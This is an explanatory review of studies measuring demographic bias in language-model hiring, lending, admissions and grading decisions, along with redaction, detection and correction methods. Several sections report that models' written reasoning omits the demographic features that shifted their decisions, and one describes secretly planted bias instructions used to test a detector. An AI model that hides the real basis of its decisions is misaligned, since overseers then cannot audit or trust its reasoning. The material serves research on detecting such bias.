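Hiding a feature works only if the remaining text does not reveal it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore, signaling four ethnicities and two genders through details that anonymization usually leaves in. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, signaled race by adding membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one. As they acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region, so it provides information relevant to the task as well as a clue to race.

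California prosecutors must make an initial charging decision from police reports without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin color. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built a tool called bc2 with GPT-4.1 to redact these reports, and evaluated it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The tool missed at least one legally required redaction in 3.3% of narratives.

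Even a perfect redaction leaves clues to a person's race. Walia and colleagues had another language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 reports, then trained a classifier on the ratings that would remain after each kind of redaction. They measured the probability that the classifier ranks a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.821 for the full reports and 0.702 after the redactions the law requires. Also removing locations, hairstyles and eye color, as bc2 does, lowered it to 0.627. Basic facts alone, such as the alleged offense, gave 0.529, so the extra redactions removed about 43% of the avoidable signal that remained after the legally required ones.

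The measure summarizes all reports, so it can hide a clue that is rare but decisive. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for a lending company, therefore looks for the most revealing value of each feature. Let $\pi$ be a group's share of all applicants, and let $B$ be the number of times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. The share of group members among applicants with that value is:

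$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and 5% of its members but 0.1% of other applicants list a certain college. Then $B$ is 50 and $T$ is 85%. The college's overall correlation with the group is weak because fewer than 1% of résumés list it, but listing it is strong evidence that an applicant belongs to the group. Sharma flags a feature when $B$ exceeds a chosen limit for any of the feature's values. Using the same limit on $B$ for every group matters because a fixed limit of 95% on $T$ would require a $B$ of 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but 614 for one that makes up 3%.

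### What redaction takes away

Deleting every proxy would also delete evidence. Walia and colleagues keep quotations in African American Vernacular English because a prosecutor should see what a witness said. In lending, the length of a credit history reveals age but also helps predict repayment. Sharma proposes adjusting such a feature, instead of removing it, until it reveals less about a person's group. This is harder for text, which has no number to adjust.

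Sometimes the protected attribute is relevant to the task. A model that advises on abdominal pain needs information about whether the patient could be pregnant, so a blinded copy would give worse advice. Deferring to the copy is therefore right only after someone has decided that the hidden feature should not affect the answer.

Redaction can also have off-target effects. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a program removed private details from prompts, and a small model answered both the original and redacted versions. A judge model preferred the answers to the original prompts 75% to 80% of the time, though the samples contained only 20 to 50 prompts. In Christian and Mazor's blinded scenarios, a model might read "they" as a non-binary person or as several people, and part of the measured distance would then come from the pronoun. Walia and colleagues warn that a prosecutor who mostly sees defendants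 from one group may assume that every anonymous defendant belongs to it, and models may make the same mistake.

### Asking models to reason about groups

Dual prompting supplies a conclusion that the model reached without knowing the social category. *BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models to reason causally about the category itself. It put 1,788 questions to four models from 2024 and required a causal graph with each answer.

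They call a graph mistaken if it contains an arrow that does not match a real causal relation. They call it biased if a path leads from a social category to an outcome that ought to be fair between groups, such as intelligence or access to a loan. The same kind of path is "contextually grounded" if the outcome has no such requirement, as with a disease or a historical event.

A biased question asks, for example, who is more likely to care for elderly parents, and the correct response names no group. A grounded question asks who mainly worked in the textile mills of the early Industrial Revolution. The third kind asks for a job, a field of study or a personality trait based on a first name, and any concrete suggestion is wrong.

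| Model | Biased questions | Grounded questions | Questions about names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | 10.2% | 92.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8% | 92.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the wrong answers to biased questions came with a biased graph. For the questions about names, 46% to 63% of the wrong answers came with a graph in which the model inferred a gender or race from the name and then applied a stereotype. When the models avoided bias, they refused, named a cause other than the social category, or limited the claim to a specific context.

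Requiring a graph seems to have lowered two of the models' accuracy on the biased questions. Without that requirement, Gemini scored 27.1% and Claude 30.0%, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. Xie and colleagues conclude that requiring causal reasoning probably has a limited effect, but Claude's accuracy was nearly ten times as high without the graph. The required output format included an answer "without any explanation", which may have discouraged refusals and qualifications.

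Xie and colleagues had a language model write the questions that other models would be most likely to answer with bias, and the prompts call for a group or a job as the answer. The low scores therefore don't estimate how often models are biased in ordinary use. Some of the "wrong" answers are also accurate descriptions. For example, women provide more of the care for elderly parents in many countries, and stating this is different from claiming that they should.

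The definition of a biased graph has the same problem. It counts a graph as biased if it contains a path from a social category to an outcome that ought to be fair, such as a path from gender through social expectations to caregiving. But that graph may correctly describe how unequal treatment arises, and anyone trying to reduce the inequality would need it. A model's use of gender to explain a statistic about caregivers is also weak evidence that it would use gender to make a decision about an individual applicant.

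The graphs also may not influence the answers. Xie and colleagues had Gemma draw the graph before answering instead of after, and the answer stayed the same for 65 of 72 questions. They take this as evidence that the graph is not just a justification made up afterwards, but the answers would also stay the same if the graph had no influence on them. A better test would be to edit an arrow in the graph and check whether the answer changes.

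## Measured effects on hiring, lending and grading decisions

Hiding a feature, or telling a model to ignore it, helps only if someone already suspects that the feature matters. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically looks for features that shift a model's decisions but rarely appear among the reasons the model writes down. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leaves it to the user to judge whether the shift is wrong.

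Researchers tested seven models on three yes-or-no decisions: whether to interview an applicant for a software job at Meta (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3.

### Searching for unmentioned biases

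The search has four steps:

1. The program groups the inputs into ten clusters and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs, but none of the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might sway a biased reader.
2. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an input for each feature, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. GPT-5.2 rates a sample of the pairs for other changes, and the program drops any feature with fewer than 75% acceptable pairs. This removed 235 of 556 features.
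3. GPT-5-mini reads the tested model's reasoning. The program drops a feature if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed between versions.
4. For the remaining features, the program tests whether the changed decisions lean one way.

The last step uses McNemar's test. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, and $n_-$ the number in which it accepts only the version without it. For $N$ pairs, the effect and the test statistic are:

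$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Testing many features will produce some false positives by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features tested. They tested 76 features for GPT-4.1 in hiring, which gives a threshold of about 0.07%.

The program starts with 20 inputs per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. Checking the result repeatedly also gives chance more opportunities, so the threshold is stricter early on. If $\alpha'$ is the final threshold, $t_s$ the share of the data used by stage $s$, $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha'/2}$ the normal value that corresponds to $\alpha'$, the threshold at that stage is:

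$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

With a final threshold of 0.001, a feature needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass with half the data. The program also stops testing features that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules reduce the number of queries by about a third.

### Rewording noise and one-sided wording

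Suppose rewording alone changes 100 decisions in 1,000 pairs, 50 in each direction. These changes cancel in the numerator of McNemar's test statistic, so they cannot create an apparent effect, but they enlarge the denominator, which makes a real effect harder to detect. If the feature itself adds 30 acceptances, the counts are 80 and 50, and the statistic is 6.9 (p ≈ 0.009). Without the changes from rewording, the counts would be 30 and 0, and the statistic would be 30.

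The counts would also be 80 and 50 if the feature had no effect and the rewriter made every version with the feature slightly more persuasive. Neither a test of direction nor a larger sample can distinguish this from an effect of the feature itself.

Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when applicants wrote formally, but in one published example the content changes along with the tone. In the casual version, the applicant has been "pretty good" with money and wants a vacation to relax. In the formal version, the applicant manages money "diligently" and wants to take the family. Gemma rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, in which the applicant also claims better habits and has a more sympathetic purpose. A paraphrase baseline would help only if its rewrites could reveal content changes that favor one version, for example by making the same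 kinds of change without changing the tone.

The edits for gender and race are narrower. Most replace only names and pronouns, although changing "Neil" to "Neila" also replaces a common name with a rare one.

### Effects in seven models

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted women than men, and Black or other minority applicants than white or majority ones. A range means several differently worded edits for the same attribute passed the test. "None" means the search reported no unmentioned effect.

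| Model | Hiring: gender | Hiring: race | Loans: gender | Loans: race | Admissions: gender | Admissions: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 3.3 | 2.1 | none | none | 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none | none | none | none | 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none | 2.7–2.8 | none | 4.3 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | none | 2.6–2.7 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | none | none | none |
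| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 6.0 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | none | 3.7–6.0 | none | 4.6 |

Every effect in the table favors women or minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Religion has no bearing on whether someone will repay a loan, so this difference in approvals is also bias in the normative sense.

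The published confidence intervals are misleading. Of the 52 reported effects, 17 have 95% intervals that include zero, although all of them passed a much stricter significance test. This is probably because the intervals use a formula for two independent samples, while McNemar's test accounts for the data being paired. For the religion effect, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, but the reported p-value implies a paired interval of roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points.

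Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline results. Those thresholds may leave out some biased features, but they don't make the reported effect sizes too small. Estimates that chance has inflated are more likely to pass a strict threshold. If a true effect of 2 points passes only when the sample happens to show 3, the published number will be too high.

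The search also excludes the effects of features that the model cites in its responses, and these effects can be much larger. Flawless English raised acceptance in a hiring test by 21.5 points, but the search did not report it because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Grok has few entries in the table partly because it openly discusses demographics. It mentioned one racial cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A feature that a model mentions may still have influenced its decision, and the program drops many such features before testing their effect. An entry of "None" in the table is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

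QwQ-32B favored résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job did not require it. To test whether other languages had the same effect, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model but by at most 2.5 in the others. This suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish signals, but none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

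To test the search, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favor or penalize particular features. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the feature. The instructions probably created effects much larger than 2 or 3 points, so the test provides little evidence about whether the search can detect effects that small.

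### Hiring with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects in the same résumés by hand. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they averaged each result over four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models had racial gaps below 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name and location to the prompt, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants.

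GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details when they could answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Gaps reached 12 points in some conditions and always favored Black and female applicants. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

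Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details induce bias. Part of the change could come from measuring bias in percentage points, since context also affects how many applicants a model accepts. Suppose being Black always adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview. If a model interviews 50% of white applicants, the gap is 10 points, but if it interviews 95%, the gap is less than 2. Although the larger gap matters to applicants either way, comparing log-odds across the prompts would show whether the details create a preference or only move more applicants close to the threshold.

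The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for these decisions mentioned race or gender.

Because instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations instead. They averaged each layer's representations of texts about each group and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, as a direction $u_d$ for race or gender. They then moved every representation $v$ to the midpoint $b_d$ between the two groups along that direction:

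$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

The expression in angle brackets measures how far $v$ lies along the direction. For example, if the male and female averages lie at 2 and 6, the edit moves every text to 4 along that direction. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all the tests, and usually to below 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models.

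The edit requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only write prompts cannot use it. Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from texts with explicit demographic cues, but the edit also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges. That preference is therefore unlikely to be caused only by a college's prestige or region.

The direction of hiring bias has changed over time. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favored white and male applicants, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favored Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant average gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues used one standard instruction throughout, and Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to retest GPT-5.4-mini with other prompts before calling it unbiased.

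### Comparing effects with explanations

The 30% cutoff in *Biases in the Blind Spot* classifies each feature as mentioned or unmentioned. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how closely a model's explanations match the effects of everything in a question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

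For each concept $C$ in a question, such as the candidates' ages, GPT-4o writes versions with the concept changed or removed. If $p$ contains the model's answer probabilities for the original question and $p_{c}$ those for version $c$, the causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the $K$ versions:

$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \text{KL}(p_{c},\, p)$$

The explanation-implied effect of a concept is the share of explanations that cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between this share and each concept's causal effect on the model's answers. A faithful model often cites the concepts that strongly affect its answers and rarely cites the others.

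Matton and colleagues drew 50 responses per question. If a model chooses an answer about half the time, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which could hide a moderate effect. They therefore fitted one hierarchical model to all the questions. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size, although the direction may vary. A simplified version of the calculation is:

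$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sigma_K^2}{\sigma_K^2 + v}\; b$$

Here $b$ is the effect measured on one question, in log-odds, $v$ is its sampling variance, and $\sigma_K$ is the typical size of effects in the category. With 50 responses per version and probabilities near one half, $v$ is about 0.16. A measured effect of 1.0 then becomes 0.8 in a category where $\sigma_K$ is 0.8, and 0.2 in a category where $\sigma_K$ is 0.2. The adjustment reduces noise, but it understates an effect that is unusually large for its category.

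The table gives the faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals, on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. A high score also doesn't mean a model is fair. In one question, a rich man checks the oven temperature at a bake sale while a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and never cited wealth. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help. Mentioning wealth had made it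 more cautious, probably because of safety training.

GPT-3.5 did the same, but it was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one. Because the divergence has no sign, it does not distinguish caution from prejudice, and noise from rewording does not cancel as it does in McNemar's test.

On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Mental state may be a good reason for the answer, so an unfaithful explanation can leave out relevant evidence as well as bias.

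### Order effects in models that grade answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers is an ideal feature to study because an experimenter can reverse it without changing a word. Order doesn't affect which answer is better, so any effect it has on the verdict is bias.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about its size. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. The result was at most 0.04 for all five judges. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used a similar score and got an average of 0.14 across twelve judges and seven languages. Some of their results are:

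| Judge | Preference for first position | First position wins in both orders | Second position wins in both orders | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
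| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no position effect in either study, while the largest effects in *PRIMEAPE* come from small open-weight models. The studies directly conflict on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored +0.19 in one and at most 0.04 in the other.

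The test material may explain the difference. Soumik gave the judges two identical answers, so a judge that detected the match could declare a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues used answers from different models, and their judges declared ties far less often than people did. A judge that uses position only to decide close cases would look unbiased in the first test and biased in the second. The prompts also differed. Soumik asked for reasoning, while Mikhailov and colleagues asked for five verdicts at once with no reasoning. The result from different answers is more relevant to anyone comparing real answers.

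Order can affect a model's verdicts even when its score is near zero. DeepSeek-V3 had no preference for either position on average, but 22% of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also used real pairs and found a similar pattern in 21 judges. It measured how far the first answer's win rate was from one half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, these numbers would be twice as large on the scale used in *PRIMEAPE*.

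Even the direction of position bias can change with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries from SummEval, swapping the order of summaries affected 329 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The model chose the second position both times in 273 of these cases and the first in 27, the opposite of its preference in *PRIMEAPE*. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 of 908 affected cases and the first in one. A correction for position estimated on one task could therefore make verdicts on another worse.

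The measured effect of swapping two answers also depends on how the experimenter reads the judge's verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the probabilities of the judge's first token with the verdict it gave after writing a full response. In 924 pairs for which the judge did not begin with a verdict, swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token and 47.5% of those read from the full response. Using the first token barely affected measured accuracy in most conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

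### Length and the regression adjustment

Length is much harder to isolate than order. Arcuschin and colleagues tried three ways of changing the length of résumés, and their quality check rejected all three. In a sample of their edits, changing the length also added or removed duties and achievements. An employer might therefore prefer the longer versions for the extra information rather than the length.

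AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, faced this problem in 2024. It compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and reports how often the judge prefers them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what this win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

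$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first part compares the tested model $m$ with the baseline $b$. The second applies tanh to the difference in length, $L_m - L_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. Because tanh levels off, making a very long answer even longer adds little. The third part accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions.

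Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the model wins with probability 0.60, compared with 0.45 without that term.

The method treats length as a mediator between the choice of model and the judge's preference, and estimates a controlled direct effect with the length difference held at zero. It raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also asked models for concise or detailed answers and compared the win rates:

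| Model | Original: concise | Original: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction works very well for the first two models, but for GPT-4 it shrinks the gap between concise and detailed answers only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Measured in log-odds, the gap falls by about 40%, which still leaves a large gap. Some of what remains may be legitimate, because a model asked to be concise may leave out useful information.

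The main weakness of the adjustment is that the regression accounts for an answer's length but not its content. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the length term captures part of that effect, and setting it to zero removes task signal. Dubois and colleagues guarded against a related trick, in which a developer truncates a model's bad answers so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. They penalized large length coefficients so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

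The adjustment also needs overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length made one model's corrected win rate vary between 23% and 29%.

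### Length and style in newer judges

Soumik tried to separate length from quality with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but meant to contain no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete answer with the end cut off, so the longer one was better. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. The table shows the judges' preferences for longer answers in the first set, and for answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose with the same content.

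| Judge | Preference for padded answers | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length preference can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for concise answers may be due to chance. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier calculation mixed up position with length. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all the judges prefer concise answers, which is inconsistent with the corrected numbers.

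People also like formatting, so some of the preference for it may be relevant to the task rather than bias. Two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap of 17 to 40 points estimates bias better than the judges' preference alone, though two annotators are too few to set a reliable standard.

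*PRIMEAPE* makes the same comparison for length with far more data. Its judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did in 60.2%, so most of the judges' apparent length bias matches human preferences. Reber and colleagues likewise found that simple comparisons exaggerate length effects in reward models. On overall quality, the judges favored the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also differ in content, so even this excess is not purely an effect of length.

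Soumik had language models judge pairs of answers using a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if the two runs disagreed. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. On LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, so every tie is an error. Swapping alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy there from 73.4% to 62.3% because some correct verdicts became ties. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders would cancel a constant bias toward one position without forcing ties.

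### Which models the numbers describe

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), the newest study of language-model judges, found no position bias in any of five judges from 2026, but all five favoured longer answers. They were less biased overall than two judges from 2024. In the study's test of sentiment, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in changed verdicts. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, so an average over a small set of rewrites could be very misleading.

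The newest model with a hiring estimate here is GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. The lending and admissions effects were measured on models released in 2025, and the comparisons of effects with explanations used models available in 2024. OpenAI's models went from favoring white applicants to favoring Black applicants in just over a year, so none of these estimates should be applied to a model from the second half of 2026 without a new test.
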